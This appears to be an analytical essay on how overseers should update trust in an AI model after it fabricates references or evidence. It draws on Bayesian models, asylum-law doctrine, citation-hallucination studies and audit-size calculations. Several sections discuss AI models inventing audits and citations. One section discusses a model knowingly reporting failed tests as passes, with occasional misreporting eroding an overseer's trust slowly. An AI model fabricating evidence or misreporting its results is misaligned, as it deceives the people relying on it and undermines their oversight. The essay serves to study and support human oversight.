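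Philosophers' cases of people whose reasoning may be impaired by a drug or high altitude differ in some ways from the case of an AI that fabricates evidence. The failure rate for the task is known in those cases, but nobody has a standard figure for how well a model reasons after inventing one audit. Thin air affects all of a pilot's thinking, while a model that invents references may still add up correctly. The person can only recheck their work with the same possibly impaired mind, but someone overseeing a model can use a calculator, a colleague or the original documents.

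An overseer can also reasonably let doubt about an AI's reasoning spread further than a person can let doubt about their own. Schoenfield, in *Deferring to Doubt*, suggests that no principle can justify dropping beliefs when someone doubts their own reasoning without also leading to scepticism about everything. That would be a disaster for a person, who can't do without their own reasoning. An overseer can throw away an AI's report, which may be wasteful but sometimes takes less work than finding out which parts are sound.

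Horowitz's objection does apply here. An overseer who assumes the model's conclusions are right and then scores the model on them will give it a perfect record no matter what it fabricates, so the check has to come from outside the model's own reasoning.

Christensen's original case also applies directly to the overseer's own work. An overseer who found the report convincing and approved it before anybody noticed the invented audit should be less confident in their own reading. That includes their reading of the other passages they approved, even those where they remember checking the argument, until they or somebody else looks again.

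### Where in the process the invention happened

An AI system's work has stages, and a fabrication at one stage should lower confidence in some of the other stages more than in others, unlike a pilot's impairment, which affects everything the pilot does. The table uses the welfare software example.

| Stage | Example of an invention | What it puts in doubt | What it mostly leaves alone |
|---|---|---|---|
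| Search | The model reports a search it never ran | Any statement that it found no contrary evidence | Documents it did retrieve, which the overseer can open |
| Reading | It credits a real document with a finding that isn't there | Its summaries of other documents | Calculations that don't use the summaries |
| Recall | It writes down a nonexistent audit from memory | Other names, dates and figures from memory | Summaries of documents it had in front of it |
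| Inference | It reports the result of a test it never ran | Every later step that uses the result, and other results with no log | The documents it collected earlier |
| Write-up | It adds an audit while formatting the references | The reference list, and any text it rewrote at the same time | Findings already present in dated drafts |

A fabricated result may have corrupted later work that used it. It is also evidence about the model's habits, so it casts doubt on earlier work. A model that made up a plausible result to fill a gap in its testing may also have filled gaps in its reading. The overseer can check by comparing a few of the model's summaries with the original documents.

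A fabrication at the inference stage is usually the most serious, because the model has made up a result that its argument needed. Faulty recall is the most common source of invented references and the easiest to contain, since models are known to be poor at recalling arbitrary details. Chen and colleagues found that probes trained on author names were nearly useless on titles, a small hint that a model's errors can be quite local. However, they tested only parts of references, so their result can't show that a model that is bad at recalling audits is good at reading them.

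Deloitte says the fabrications arose during the write-up, which is the most reassuring stage for them to have occurred. But it also says it used AI at that stage to shorten the summary of *Amato*, the case that the invented judicial quotation concerned, so work that people describe as formatting can change the substance of a report.

Agents often resume searching after they start writing, so the log is a better guide to the order of events than the report's layout. The model's written reasoning can help, though it may not reflect how the model reached its answer. If nobody can tell which stage produced the fabrication, every stage that could have produced it is in doubt.

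### When checking makes the author irrelevant

A suspect's fingerprints at a crime scene are evidence of guilt because they suggest that the suspect was there. In Weatherson's example, a detective already knows that the suspect was there when the crime took place, so the fingerprints add nothing. The suspect's presence *screens off* the fingerprints. In symbols, C screens off B as evidence for A when B supports A by itself but

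P(A | B, C) = P(A | C)

A good argument can screen off its author in the same way. If H is the conclusion, and the overseer has checked the whole argument, then

P(H | argument, author) = P(H | argument)

and it no longer matters whether the author is a careful auditor or a chatbot that invents books. This holds exactly only when the argument contains everything relevant and the overseer is able to judge it. A layperson who finds a legal argument convincing may have missed an error that a lawyer would see. The author may also have left out contrary evidence, which nobody can detect by checking what is on the page.

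A mathematical proof comes closest to the ideal, since no further information can undo a valid proof from true premises. *Probabilistic proofs and the collective epistemic goals of mathematicians* discusses Kenny Easwaran's idea that such proofs are *transferable*, meaning another mathematician can verify the result without relying on the author's testimony.

Suppose a model writes a proof in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step, and cites an invented paper in a comment. If the computer accepts the proof, the invented paper has no effect on the theorem. The overseer should still check that the formal statement matches the intended theorem and that the proof doesn't assume anything unproved. If the model assumed an unproved lemma and credited it to the invented paper, the theorem has lost its support.

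A data analysis with code can only be partly checked this way. Suppose the model analyses the department's records and reports that the software wrongly suspends payments more often in one region than elsewhere. Rerunning the code shows whether it produces that result from the data file, and reading the code shows whether the calculation matches the description. But the file could be invented or incomplete, and the model could have tried many comparisons and reported only the one that showed a difference. With 20 independent comparisons and no real differences, the chance that at least one is significant at the usual 5 per cent level is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or 64 per cent.

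Mathematicians have the same worry about *probabilistic proofs*. To show that a large number is almost certainly prime, an author can pick ten smaller numbers at random and use each in a test that a non-prime passes at most a quarter of the time. A non-prime would pass all ten less than once in a million attempts. Readers can repeat the calculations, but, as *Deductive proofs* (2012) points out, they have to trust that the author didn't cherry-pick the numbers. An invented reference elsewhere in a model's data analysis gives the overseer less reason to trust that the model didn't cherry-pick its results. The overseer should get the records directly from the department and check the log for comparisons that the model ran but left out.

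A forecast based on judgment is the hardest kind of conclusion to evaluate independently of the model that made it. If a model gives a 70 per cent chance that the department will replace the software within two years, the overseer can check the facts it mentions but not whether it weighed them well. Asking again shows only whether the model gives a similar figure. The forecast is about as reliable as the model's record on similar questions, so an invented source should lower confidence more here than in the other two cases. If that source supplied the starting figure, such as a study of how often governments replace such systems, the overseer should discard the 70 per cent and make a new forecast from a real starting figure.

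### A ten-step argument

Most long reports mix steps that the overseer can check with steps they have to take on trust. Suppose the model argues in ten steps, from the benefit rules and the software's code, that the software wrongly suspends payments. The argument fails if any step is wrong. If each step has a 98 per cent chance of being right, and the steps are independent, the chance that the whole argument holds is

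0.98¹⁰ ≈ 0.82

The overseer then discovers an invented reference in the report. Six of the steps are easy to verify, and all six turn out to be right. The other four depend on the model's reading of documents that the overseer can't get, and because of the fabrication the overseer now gives each of them only a 90 per cent chance. The argument then holds with probability

1⁶ × 0.90⁴ ≈ 0.66

| What the overseer has checked | Chance that each unchecked step is right | Chance that the argument holds |
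|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 98% | 82% |
| Six steps | 98% | 92% |
| Nothing | 90% | 35% |
| Six steps | 90% | 66% |

Small doubts about individual steps add up quickly in a long argument. Verifying six steps raises the chance that every step is correct from 35 to 66 per cent, but the argument is still less secure than it seemed before anyone checked it.

The calculation assumes that none of the ten steps relies on the invented source. If one step is "an audit found this fault", that step is false and the argument as written fails, even if the other nine are sound. The overseer would have to replace that step or find a way to reach the conclusion without it.

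The software could be faulty even if the argument fails, so the probability that it is faulty is higher than 66 per cent. If the conclusion would still have a 50 per cent chance of being true when the argument fails, its overall probability is 0.66 + 0.34 × 0.5, or 83 per cent. If that chance is only 20 per cent, the overall probability is about 72 per cent. These figures already include the doubt that the fabrication casts on the model's work, so applying the earlier ratio for the fabrication as well would count much of that doubt twice.

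Independence means that learning whether one step is right wouldn't change the chances for the others. This is often false when one model has done all the work. If the four unchecked steps all rest on the same reading of the same regulation, they are either all right or all wrong, and the chance that all four are right is 90 per cent. If no two of them can be wrong at once, the chance is 1 − 4 × 0.1, or 60 per cent. The figure for independent steps, 66 per cent, is close to the bottom of this range, so shared causes of error usually make the whole argument more likely to hold than the multiplied figure.

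Shared causes also make each further check more informative. Suppose that, given everything the overseer has seen so far, there is an 80 per cent chance that the model understood the documents. Each step is right 98 per cent of the time if it did, and only 58 per cent of the time if it misunderstood them. Each step still has a 90 per cent chance of being right overall, but the chance that all four are right is 76 per cent.

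Now the overseer obtains the documents for one of the four steps. If that step is wrong, the model probably misunderstood the documents, and the chance that the other three are all correct falls to 31 per cent. If it is right, the chance rises to about 85 per cent. If the steps were independent, the chance would be 73 per cent in both cases. The six steps that the overseer verified earlier may be little evidence of whether the model understood the documents, because they were the easy ones and it may have got them right either way.

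Some steps may also be more doubtful than others. If the overseer finds from the log that the model fabricated the evidence while reading one particular document, they might give the step that uses that document a 70 per cent chance of being right and the other three steps 98 per cent each. If the steps are independent, the argument again holds with probability 66 per cent. Verifying the most doubtful step would raise that to 94 per cent, whereas verifying one of four equally doubtful steps would raise it only to 73 per cent.

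## Revising confidence in the model's other outputs

The overseer probably has other work from the same model. In the welfare software example, suppose the department also has a memo on the benefit rules that the model wrote last month and a spreadsheet of payments that it prepared in a separate session. Nobody has found a fault in either. The ten-step calculation dealt with doubts inside one report, and it is less obvious how far those doubts should extend to work on another topic.

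### What NeurIPS, arXiv and the ACL decided

Two scientific bodies faced a similar choice in 2026 and responded in opposite ways. In January the company GPTZero reported more than 100 invented citations in at least 53 papers accepted by NeurIPS, one of the main AI conferences. Goldman (2026), in *NeurIPS, one of the world's top academic AI conferences, accepted research papers*, quotes the NeurIPS board's reply that the content of such papers is "not necessarily invalidated". The board suggested an innocent explanation: authors might give a model a partial description of a reference and ask it to produce the formatted entry.

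The preprint server arXiv was much harsher. According to 404 Media, Thomas Dietterich, who chairs its computer science section, wrote that if a submission contains incontrovertible evidence that the authors didn't check a model's output, "we can't trust anything in the paper". His examples include invented references and a leftover note from the model telling the author to fill in a table with real numbers. The penalty is a one-year ban, after which arXiv will take the authors' papers only once a reputable peer-reviewed venue has accepted them.

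Dietterich's inference is about people's diligence. The authors could have looked up their references and evidently didn't, so they may have skipped other checks too. An overseer can reason the same way about a contractor who submits a report. But an overseer who prompted the model directly learns nothing about anyone's diligence from the invented audit, and needs another reason to doubt last month's memo.

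When the ACL rejected more than 100 papers it had already accepted, its programme chairs wrote that a fabricated citation compromises "the integrity of the entire document". They applied this rule whether a person or a model had invented the reference. The ACL's executive later decided that the papers must go through the normal resubmission process, so the same findings may still appear with a corrected reference list. That decision is hard to reconcile with the chairs' statement if it is read literally, but makes sense if they meant that the paper needs another review.

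In an ironically titled blog post, *Machine learning research is not serious research*, Jessica Hullman argues that conferences should treat an invented reference like an invented experimental result, regardless of how many references are false or how likely the paper's main conclusions are to be right. A friend of hers once gave a model a complete and correct reference list to reformat, and the model added a nonexistent paper with the friend as one of its authors. Hullman accepts that such accidents happen. But she argues that machine-learning researchers know what errors models make, so if they leave no time to check, accuracy can't be much of a priority for them. In her view, a lenient statement from NeurIPS tempts them to keep taking chances.

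One commenter replied that many references are a formality, like the study a health paper cites to show that a disease is bad. The commenter said the seriousness of the offence should depend on what the reference supported.

Hullman's argument is fairly strong when applied to conferences, because a strict rule can change what future authors do. But the argument gives an overseer no reason to think the memo is wrong, and throwing the memo away wouldn't deter the model. An overseer who employs people to use the model might still want a strict rule for them.

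### "False in one thing, false in everything"

Lawyers have an old maxim for this, *falsus in uno, falsus in omnibus*, or "false in one thing, false in everything". Fleszar (2017), in *Finding Firm Ground*, a US Justice Department newsletter article on asylum cases, describes it as discretionary, meaning a judge may disbelieve all of a witness's testimony because of one falsehood but doesn't have to. Asylum cases make a good comparison because applicants often have little to offer except their own word and documents that nobody can authenticate.

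US appeals courts disagree about how freely judges may use the maxim. The First Circuit has upheld it almost without qualification. In *Li v. Holder* (2013), the Ninth Circuit also allowed it, over a dissent, but only for falsehoods that are both material and conscious. The Seventh Circuit is more sceptical and wants judges to separate innocent mistakes from those that show the witness is a liar.

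The most useful case for an overseer is the Second Circuit's *Siewe v. Gonzales* (2007). Felix Siewe said that the police in Cameroon had jailed and beaten him over his work for an opposition party. He produced a copy of an arrest warrant that listed him as having five children, though he had testified that he had two. He also had a letter dated 5 June 2002 that gave the election date as 30 June, but the election was scheduled for 23 June and the government postponed it only after the polls had opened. The immigration judge found that the warrant was not authentic and disbelieved Siewe, and the appeals court let the decision stand.

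In a passage that the later case *Jalloh v. Gonzales* quotes, the court wrote that one false document may "infect the balance of the alien's uncorroborated or unauthenticated evidence". The limit in that sentence matters as much as the permission. It leaves alone anything that has independent support. Fleszar lists this and four other exceptions from *Siewe*, and most have a rough equivalent for a model:

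| Exception in *Siewe* | Nearest equivalent for a model |
|---|---|
| Independent evidence corroborates the applicant's other claims | Somebody has checked the other output against real documents |
| The applicant used forged papers to escape persecution, which may even support the claim | None |
| The false evidence is wholly incidental to the claim (though a judge may still count it) | The model invented a reference for a passing remark |
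| The applicant made the false statement in an airport interview, which a refugee may find threatening | The prompt demanded references that the model had no means of finding |
| The applicant neither knew nor had reason to know that the evidence was false | The model repeated an invented reference from a web page it had retrieved |

The applicants in the Second Circuit's *Corovic v. Mukasey* (2008) relied on the same idea as the last exception, arguing that forged documents can't make an applicant untrustworthy unless the judge finds that the applicant knew of the forgery. The court granted their petition. Confabulation fits this exception less well than it may seem to, because the falsehood still comes from the model. A model that makes up an audit from memory is less like a witness who unknowingly presents a forged letter than one who fills gaps in their memory and will probably fill other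 gaps too.

The Ninth Circuit's *Singh v. Garland* (2024) considered whether disbelieving one account justifies disbelieving a later one. An immigration judge had disbelieved Ranjit Singh's account of attacks by a rival political party in India, partly because Singh's father seemed to be alive in one version and to have died in 1994 in another. Six years later, Singh asked to reopen the case because police had allegedly threatened his family over protests against new farming laws. The Board of Immigration Appeals rejected his new statement because of the old finding. The court held that the Board could not do this because the old finding concerned "dissimilar facts".

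Part of the court's reason was that the Board hears appeals and doesn't see the witness, so in the Ninth Circuit only the immigration judge may apply the maxim. The Second Circuit lets the Board rely on an earlier finding. The Ninth Circuit had allowed this in 2022 in the case of Greenwood, who had used several fake names and a fraudulent passport. That decision is easier to justify, because doubt about someone's identity affects nearly everything they say about themselves. For a model, the equivalent would be a fault in something that all its work depends on, such as a search tool that returns made-up results. An audit that the model invented from memory is closer to Singh's case, at least as far as the spreadsheet is concerned.

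### Two formal models of reliability

Philosophers have tried to formalize this kind of revision with models in which a listener updates their belief in a claim and their trust in its source together. *Formal models of source reliability* (Merdes, von Sydow and Hahn, 2020) compares the two best-known models.

Luc Bovens and Stephan Hartmann assume that a source is either perfectly reliable or a *randomizer*, which asserts claims with some fixed probability *a* whether or not they are true. Let *h* be the listener's probability for the claim and *r* the probability that the source is reliable. After the source asserts the claim, these become

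new h = h·[r + (1 − r)·a] / {h·[r + (1 − r)·a] + (1 − h)·(1 − r)·a}

new r = h·r / [h·r + (1 − r)·a]

Suppose the listener is 80 per cent sure that the source is reliable, gives the claim a 10 per cent chance and sets *a* at one half. The source's report raises the listener's confidence in the claim to 50 per cent but, because it is surprising, lowers confidence in the source to 44 per cent. In an experiment by Madsen, Hahn and Pilditch, the way people revised their beliefs gave some support to this model.

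Suppose the claim is that the cited audit exists, and the overseer confirms that it doesn't. Then *h* is zero and so is the new *r*. One fabrication proves that the source is a randomizer, so its other claims provide no evidence. This is the strictest form of the legal maxim, and it follows from the assumption that reliable sources never make mistakes. Bovens and Hartmann offer the model as a minimal description of a source the listener knows little about, which is reasonable for one report from a stranger. It fits language models poorly, because they all make some mistakes.

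Erik Olsson's model allows for degrees. The listener spreads their belief over every possible reliability *x*, from 0 (always wrong) through one half (random) to 1 (always right). If *M* is the average of that spread, the source's assertion of a claim changes the claim's probability to

new P(H) = M·P(H) / [M·P(H) + (1 − M)·(1 − P(H))]

and the listener multiplies the weight on each reliability *x* by a factor proportional to

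x·P(H) + (1 − x)·(1 − P(H))

When the claim turns out to be false, that factor is 1 − *x*, so the higher reliabilities lose the most weight. With the kind of distribution that Merdes and colleagues use, the overseer can then update by counting right and wrong answers. If an overseer's trust in a model is equivalent to having seen 8 right answers out of 10, one fabrication lowers it from 80 per cent to 8 out of 11, or 73 per cent. If it is equivalent to having seen 80 right answers out of 100, one fabrication lowers it only to 79 per cent. Neither the maxim nor Bovens and Hartmann's basic model accounts for this difference.

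Merdes and colleagues warn that in both models, a listener who never learns whether a claim was true judges the source by whether it agrees with what they already thought. An overseer who dislikes the memo's conclusion would trust the model less for that reason alone. If the listener revises after each report, the final result also depends on the order of the reports, which is hard to defend as rational. Merdes and colleagues conclude that neither model explains how someone could learn whether an unfamiliar source is reliable. The alternative is to compare the source's past claims with what turned out to be true. An overseer can do this for references by looking them up, and once they know the outcomes, the order no longer matters.

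### A careful state and a careless state

A simple model between these two allows for mistakes but still treats one failure as informative. Suppose the AI is either in a careful state, where it invents 2 per cent of its references, or in a careless state, where it invents 40 per cent. A missing search tool or an unfamiliar subject might cause the careless state. The overseer starts out 80 per cent sure that the AI is in the careful state.

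One invention is 20 times as likely in the careless state as in the careful one (40/2). The starting odds of 1 to 4 become 20 to 4, or 5 to 1, so the careless state is now 83 per cent likely. Each good reference then multiplies those odds by 60/98. After five good ones they are

5 × (0.60/0.98)⁵ ≈ 0.43

which is a probability of 30 per cent.

| What the overseer has found | Chance of the careless state | Chance that the next reference is invented |
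|---|---|---|
| Nothing yet | 20% | 10% |
| One invention | 83% | 34% |
| One invention and 5 good references | 30% | 13% |
| One invention and 10 good references | 4% | 3% |

Trust recovers faster than many people would expect, because a careless model would seldom produce five good references in a row. A second fabricated reference would have raised the probability that the model is careless from 83 to 99 per cent.

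How much trust recovers depends on which references the overseer checks. If all five are to famous works, even a careless model would probably get them right. If the model gets such references right 98 per cent of the time when careful and 95 per cent when careless, five correct ones lower the chance that it is careless only from 83 to 81 per cent. The overseer should therefore pick references at random or pick obscure ones.

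The same method applies to other kinds of error if they tend to occur alongside invented references. Suppose the model gets 3 per cent of its summaries wrong in the careful state and 15 per cent in the careless state. Any given summary then has a 5 per cent chance of being wrong before the overseer finds the invented reference, and a 13 per cent chance afterwards. If the two states differ only in how often the model invents references, the chance of a wrong summary stays the same. The invented audit alone isn't enough to tell which case holds.

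The size of the revision also depends on how much of the model's work shares one state. If all sessions share the same state, an invented reference in today's report raises the probability that any given reference in last month's memo is invented from 10 to 34 per cent. If each session has its own independent state, the probability stays at 10 per cent. An overseer who thinks these two possibilities equally likely should put the probability at about 22 per cent. The invented reference was equally probable under both possibilities, so it doesn't help the overseer choose between them, but checking a few of the memo's references would.

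### Choosing the comparison

To estimate any of these rates, the overseer has to decide which past cases are comparable. That set of cases is the *reference class*. The trouble is that one output belongs to many classes at once, and they can give very different answers, which philosophers call the *reference class problem*. Suppose that the overseer has checked 400 of this model's references in the past:

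| Reference class | Invented | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| All references from this model | 12 of 400 | 3% |
| References it wrote without searching | 10 of 50 | 20% |
| References on welfare law that it wrote without searching | 4 of 8 | 50% |

If the model wrote the memo without searching, the memo's references belong to all three classes. The narrowest class is the most similar to them, but eight references are too few to support a firm conclusion. The broadest class has plenty of cases, but most come from sessions with a search tool, and having one is the feature most likely to make a difference.

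The overseer can combine the two narrower classes with the same counting as before. If the 20 per cent rate counts as much as ten checked references, two of them invented, then adding the eight actual cases, four of them invented, gives 6 out of 18, or 33 per cent. The choice of ten is a judgment, and someone who thinks welfare law is special could reasonably choose five, which would give 38 per cent. There may be no single correct figure, but the choice of classes isn't arbitrary. Tests have shown that searching, the obscurity of the subject and the wording of the prompt all affect how often models invent references, so it makes sense to divide the cases by those features before dividing them by, say, the day of the week.

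None of these classes suits the spreadsheet, which contains no references. To judge it, the overseer needs a record of how often the model's calculations have been right. The right class can also be a group of people. Australia's Department of Finance treated Deloitte as such a group when it wrote to the firm's other government clients. This was sensible because looking up references is the firm's job.

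### Evidence that errors come in groups

The evidence that fabrications cluster is strongest for model and subject, because fabrication rates differ widely between models and between fields. Within a conversation, one error can also make further errors more likely.

In *HalluCitation Matters*, Sakai, Kamigaito and Watanabe (2026) examined 17,842 papers from six computational linguistics conferences. Their software flagged references that it couldn't match to a database, and they checked those by hand, moving on to the next paper once they had confirmed one invented reference. They found 295 papers with at least one invented reference, 275 of them from 2025.

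A paper with one flagged reference contained a real invention only 5 per cent of the time. If inventions fell on flagged references at random, papers with more flags would be affected only somewhat more often. The actual figures rise much faster:

| Flagged references in the paper | Expected share of affected papers if inventions were random | Actual share |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 5% |
| 2 | 11% | 14% |
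| 3 | 15% | 41% |
| 4 | 20% | 61% |

The middle column is 1 − (1 − 0.0545)ⁿ, where *n* is the number of flags and 0.0545 is the share for papers with one flag. All ten papers with nine or more flags contained an invented reference. So a suspicious reference is considerably more likely to be fake when the same paper has other suspicious references. The bottom row covers only 28 papers, but the pattern is clear. The table may understate the clustering, because badly scanned reference lists produce several false alarms at once.

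About two thirds of the 295 affected papers had only one or two flagged references. Sakai and colleagues oppose automatic penalties because authors may unknowingly copy a false reference from Google Scholar or a reference manager.

A far larger audit, *LLM hallucinations in the wild* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2026), also found fabricated references spread thinly across papers. It checked 111 million references in 2.5 million papers from arXiv and three other collections. It measured how much the share of untraceable references had risen since before chatbots became common, so its figures describe whole collections and don't identify individual fakes. On arXiv, the share of papers with up to a tenth of their references untraceable rose by 3.6 percentage points, while the share with at least half untraceable rose by only 0.1 points. The contrast was weaker on SSRN, which hosts work in law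 and the social sciences, with rises of 7.4 and 2.0 points.

An overseer who finds one fabricated reference should still expect most of the document's other references to be real, but should consider each one more likely to be fake than before. The model may also have influenced which real references were cited. In papers with untraceable references, Zhao and colleagues found that even the valid ones were skewed towards prominent authors, as the invented ones were. The likely reason is that a model had suggested many of the valid ones too.

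### What rejected manuscripts suggest about quality

It is harder to find out whether invented references go along with other faults. Zhao and colleagues obtained 30,981 manuscripts that arXiv's moderators had rejected. By August 2025, the rate of invented references in these manuscripts was 2.2 per cent, 4.5 times the rate in accepted ones. The moderators don't systematically audit reference lists, so the difference suggests that invented references tend to appear in manuscripts with other problems. However, moderators may have rejected some manuscripts because they noticed the fake references.

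The ratio of 4.5 is less damning than it sounds. Moderators reject only a small part of what arXiv receives, and Zhao and colleagues estimate that 79 per cent of invented citations were in manuscripts that moderators accepted. Acceptance doesn't prove that a paper was sound, because moderators don't check whether results are correct.

Peer review adds little assurance that references exist. Zhao and colleagues compared 2,241 biology preprints that contained untraceable references with their published versions, and 85 per cent of those references remained. When a model takes a reference from a published paper, an overseer shouldn't assume that the journal's reviewers looked it up.

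The link with rejection may also reflect *confounding*, where a third factor produces both the invented references and the other faults. Inexperience is an obvious candidate. On arXiv, papers with invented references had last-named authors who had published 62 per cent fewer earlier papers than those on comparable papers. Invented references were also more common in papers by small teams and in fields where people use language models heavily. A novice working alone in such a field might write a weak paper without inventing anything and let a chatbot supply the references. Edward Tian, GPTZero's chief executive, told Goldman that about half of the affected NeurIPS papers were probably AI-generated or involved a lot of AI, although critics say that AI-text detectors often flag human writing.

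Confounding is a serious problem for anyone who wants to know whether invented references *cause* bad papers, but it matters less to a reader who only wants to predict quality. If inexperienced authors tend both to invent references and to write weak papers, an invented reference is still evidence of a weak paper, because it suggests that the author is inexperienced. But a reader who already knows this about the author has counted most of that evidence, so the invented reference should change their opinion less.

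The ratio of 4.5 mostly describes what careless people let through. An overseer who asked the model for the memo directly did not get it through a careless novice, so it would be a mistake to apply the ratio to the model's other outputs, such as the memo or the spreadsheet. The overseer would learn more by checking ten of the model's summaries from sessions with an invented reference and ten from sessions without one, although samples that small would reveal only a large difference between the two groups.

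### When the model had the truth in front of it

Everything so far assumes that the fabrication was a mistake. If the model knew that what it said was false, the overseer should doubt a different set of outputs. An audit mistakenly invented from memory suggests that the model is poor at recalling obscure documents, which has little bearing on how it reports the results of a program it has just run. But if the model saw that a test had failed and knowingly reported a pass, the overseer should doubt its reports wherever it had a similar reason to misreport, even on subjects it understands well.

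A calculation shows how quickly this destroys the value of a report. Suppose that an honest but fallible model misreads 2 per cent of test results in either direction. Its report that a test passed then has a likelihood ratio of 98/2, or 49. A model that reports a pass whatever happens has a ratio of 1, and its report is worthless. If *s* is the overseer's probability that the model behaves in the second way, the ratio for a reported pass is

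[(1 − s) × 0.98 + s] / [(1 − s) × 0.02 + s]

At a suspicion of 10 per cent the ratio falls from 49 to about 8, and at 50 per cent it falls to about 2. Even a modest suspicion therefore makes every unlogged pass the model has reported, on any project, much weaker evidence.

However, some outputs lose more credibility than others. A model that always reports a pass never reports a failure, so the overseer can believe a reported failure from this model almost as much as before. The same is true of other outputs that would have disappointed whoever asked for them, such as a statement that the model found no supporting audit. Answers also lose less credibility when no one had a stake in the result. A knowing falsehood is therefore a reason to doubt the model's outputs on other subjects too, but mainly those produced under the same motive or pressure.

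An occasional deceiver can do more harm than a constant one. In *Lying, more or less*, Trpin, Dobrosovestnova and Götzendorfer simulated a player who tries to work out how biased a coin is while a magician gives misleading predictions of each toss. When the magician told *partial* lies, predicting outcomes that were merely less likely than not, many predictions came true by chance. The player's trust therefore fell more slowly than it did with outright lies, and the player ended up with less accurate beliefs in the long run. Trpin and colleagues offer this as a hypothesis to test on people. They didn't study AI models, but the same mechanism would apply to a model that misreports one test in thirty. Its other 29 reports would look like a good record, though most would be about tests that passed anyway.

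After a knowing falsehood, the overseer should count how many of the test failures in the logs the model reported. The model's overall success rate is the wrong measure, because a model that reports a pass every time is right 97 per cent of the time if 29 of 30 tests passed.

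## Deciding how much to check and rely on the model afterwards

Reading logs and looking up references takes time, and no overseer can do it for everything a model produces. How much checking is worthwhile depends on how likely an error is, how serious it would be, and how much work it would take to find.

### When a check pays for itself

Suppose the department is about to act on the model's summary of a benefit rule. If the summary is wrong, the mistake will cost $10,000, counting the harm to people who lose payments as well as the department's own costs. Comparing the summary with the rule costs $150 and always reveals an error. Let p be the chance of an error, L the loss and C the cost of the check. Acting without a check has an expected loss of p × L, while checking costs C and avoids the loss. A check therefore pays when

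p × L > C, or p > C / L

Here C / L is 150/10,000, so checking pays if the chance of an error is above 1.5 per cent.

Real checks miss some errors and reject some sound work. If a check catches a share d of errors and wrongly rejects a share f of sound summaries, and each wrong rejection costs W, it pays when

p × d × L > C + (1 − p) × f × W

A check that catches 60 per cent of errors and never rejects sound work is worth its cost when the chance that a summary is wrong exceeds 2.5 per cent. The threshold is about the same for a check that catches every error but also rejects 10 per cent of sound summaries, if each of those rejections costs $1,000.

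The overseer can also discard the summary without checking it. If a correct summary is worth $1,000 to the department, the original $150 check is better than discarding the summary unless the chance of an error is above 85 per cent. Even in the most pessimistic row of the earlier worked example, the model's conclusion had a 33 per cent chance of being true, so discarding work unchecked makes sense mainly when checking is expensive or the work was never worth much.

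In the example of the careful and careless states, one invented reference raised the chance that a summary was wrong from 5 to 13 per cent. Both figures are above the 1.5 per cent threshold, so the department should have been checking such summaries all along. If a mistake would cost $2,000, the threshold is 7.5 per cent, and the invented reference makes checking worthwhile when it wasn't before. If a mistake would cost $1,000, the threshold is 15 per cent, and the department can reasonably go on without checking.

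More checks are worthwhile when each one costs less. Marchal, Chan and colleagues (2026), in *Architecting Trust in Artificial Epistemic Agents*, argue that AI agents should earn trust through demonstrated competence, good epistemic conduct and falsifiability. One way to make a summary easier to falsify is to require the exact passage and page number for each statement. If that cuts the cost of a check from $150 to $30, the threshold for checking against a $10,000 loss falls to 0.3 per cent.

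### How large an audit needs to be

To use the formula, the overseer needs an estimate of p, which can come from an audit of randomly chosen outputs. If the error rate is p, the chance that n independent outputs are all correct is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this to 5 per cent gives the upper limit for an audit that finds no errors:

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

For 60 outputs the limit is 4.9 per cent. Dividing 3 by n gives nearly the same answer for all but small audits.

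| Outputs checked, all correct | Upper limit on the error rate, with 95% confidence |
|---|---|
| 10 | 26% |
| 30 | 9.5% |
| 60 | 4.9% |
| 100 | 3.0% |
| 200 | 1.5% |
| 300 | 1.0% |

One error in 60 raises the limit to 7.7 per cent, and two raise it to 10 per cent.

The 95 per cent figure describes the audit. A model with an error rate of 5 per cent or more would have less than a 5 per cent chance of getting through 60 checks without an error. The probability that this particular model's error rate is below 5 per cent also depends on what the overseer had reason to think before the audit, and a recent fabrication is a reason to start out less confident.

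Getting the limit below 1.5 per cent takes 199 correct outputs in a row, which cost $29,850 to check at $150 each. In general, if a check costs C and a single error costs L, the overseer needs about 3L/C checks, so the audit costs about 3L whatever the price of each check. Spending that much to avoid later checks makes sense only if the model will produce several hundred more outputs of the same kind. The standard is also so strict that a model with an error rate of 1 per cent, which is low enough to go unchecked, would pass only 14 per cent of the time.

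An overseer who only wants to minimise expected costs can stop checking sooner, because the threshold formula uses the average chance of an error, not the upper limit. If they began by treating all error rates as equally likely, that average is 1/(n + 2) after n correct outputs, and it drops below 1.5 per cent after 65. If the fabrication left them with doubts equivalent to having seen 2 errors in 10 outputs, it takes 124 correct outputs to get below 1.5 per cent.

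All these figures hold only if the auditor catches every error and the outputs are independent. If the auditor catches only 80 per cent of errors, the limit after 60 clean results is 6.1 per cent. The overseer learns much less from 60 references in two reports than from 60 references in 60 reports, because errors in the same report tend to occur together.

A single random sample can also miss a serious problem in one subject. Suppose the model has produced 900 routine letters, all correct, and 100 notes on welfare law, of which 30 are wrong. The overall error rate is 3 per cent, and a random sample of 60 has a 16 per cent chance of containing no errors. If the overseer checks 30 letters and 30 notes instead, they will almost certainly find the problem. To estimate the overall error rate from this second sample, the overseer has to weight each group's rate by its size, adding 0.9 times the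 rate for letters to 0.1 times the rate for notes. Even if all 30 letters are correct, the upper limit on the error rate for letters is still 9.5 per cent, so the overseer should sample more heavily where mistakes are more likely or would do more harm.

### What a new version does to the old record

An audit tests one version of a model with a particular set of tools. When the vendor replaces the model, the overseer can keep the old results but give them less weight, because they come from a similar but different system and newer versions aren't better at everything.

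Suppose 4 of 200 outputs from the old version were wrong, a rate of 2 per cent, and 3 of the first 30 from the new version are wrong. Adding the two records gives 7 errors in 230 outputs, or 3 per cent, but this obscures the new version's errors behind the old one's good record. If the overseer counts the old record as only 20 outputs, with 0.4 errors, the estimate is 3.4 in 50, or 6.8 per cent. The figure of 20 is a judgment, and it should be smaller after a larger change to the model. The same discount applies to a bad record, so if the old version fabricated an audit, that is weaker evidence against the new version than against the old one.

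It helps to keep a private set of perhaps 100 questions with known answers, including the one that led to the fabrication, and to rerun them whenever the vendor announces a change. It also helps to rerun them after switching search on or off, because search strongly affects how often the model invents references.

### Asking a second model

Having a second model check the conclusions costs much less than having a person do it, and many people would find it reassuring if another company's model agreed with the first. But their agreement is weaker evidence if the two models tend to make the same mistakes.

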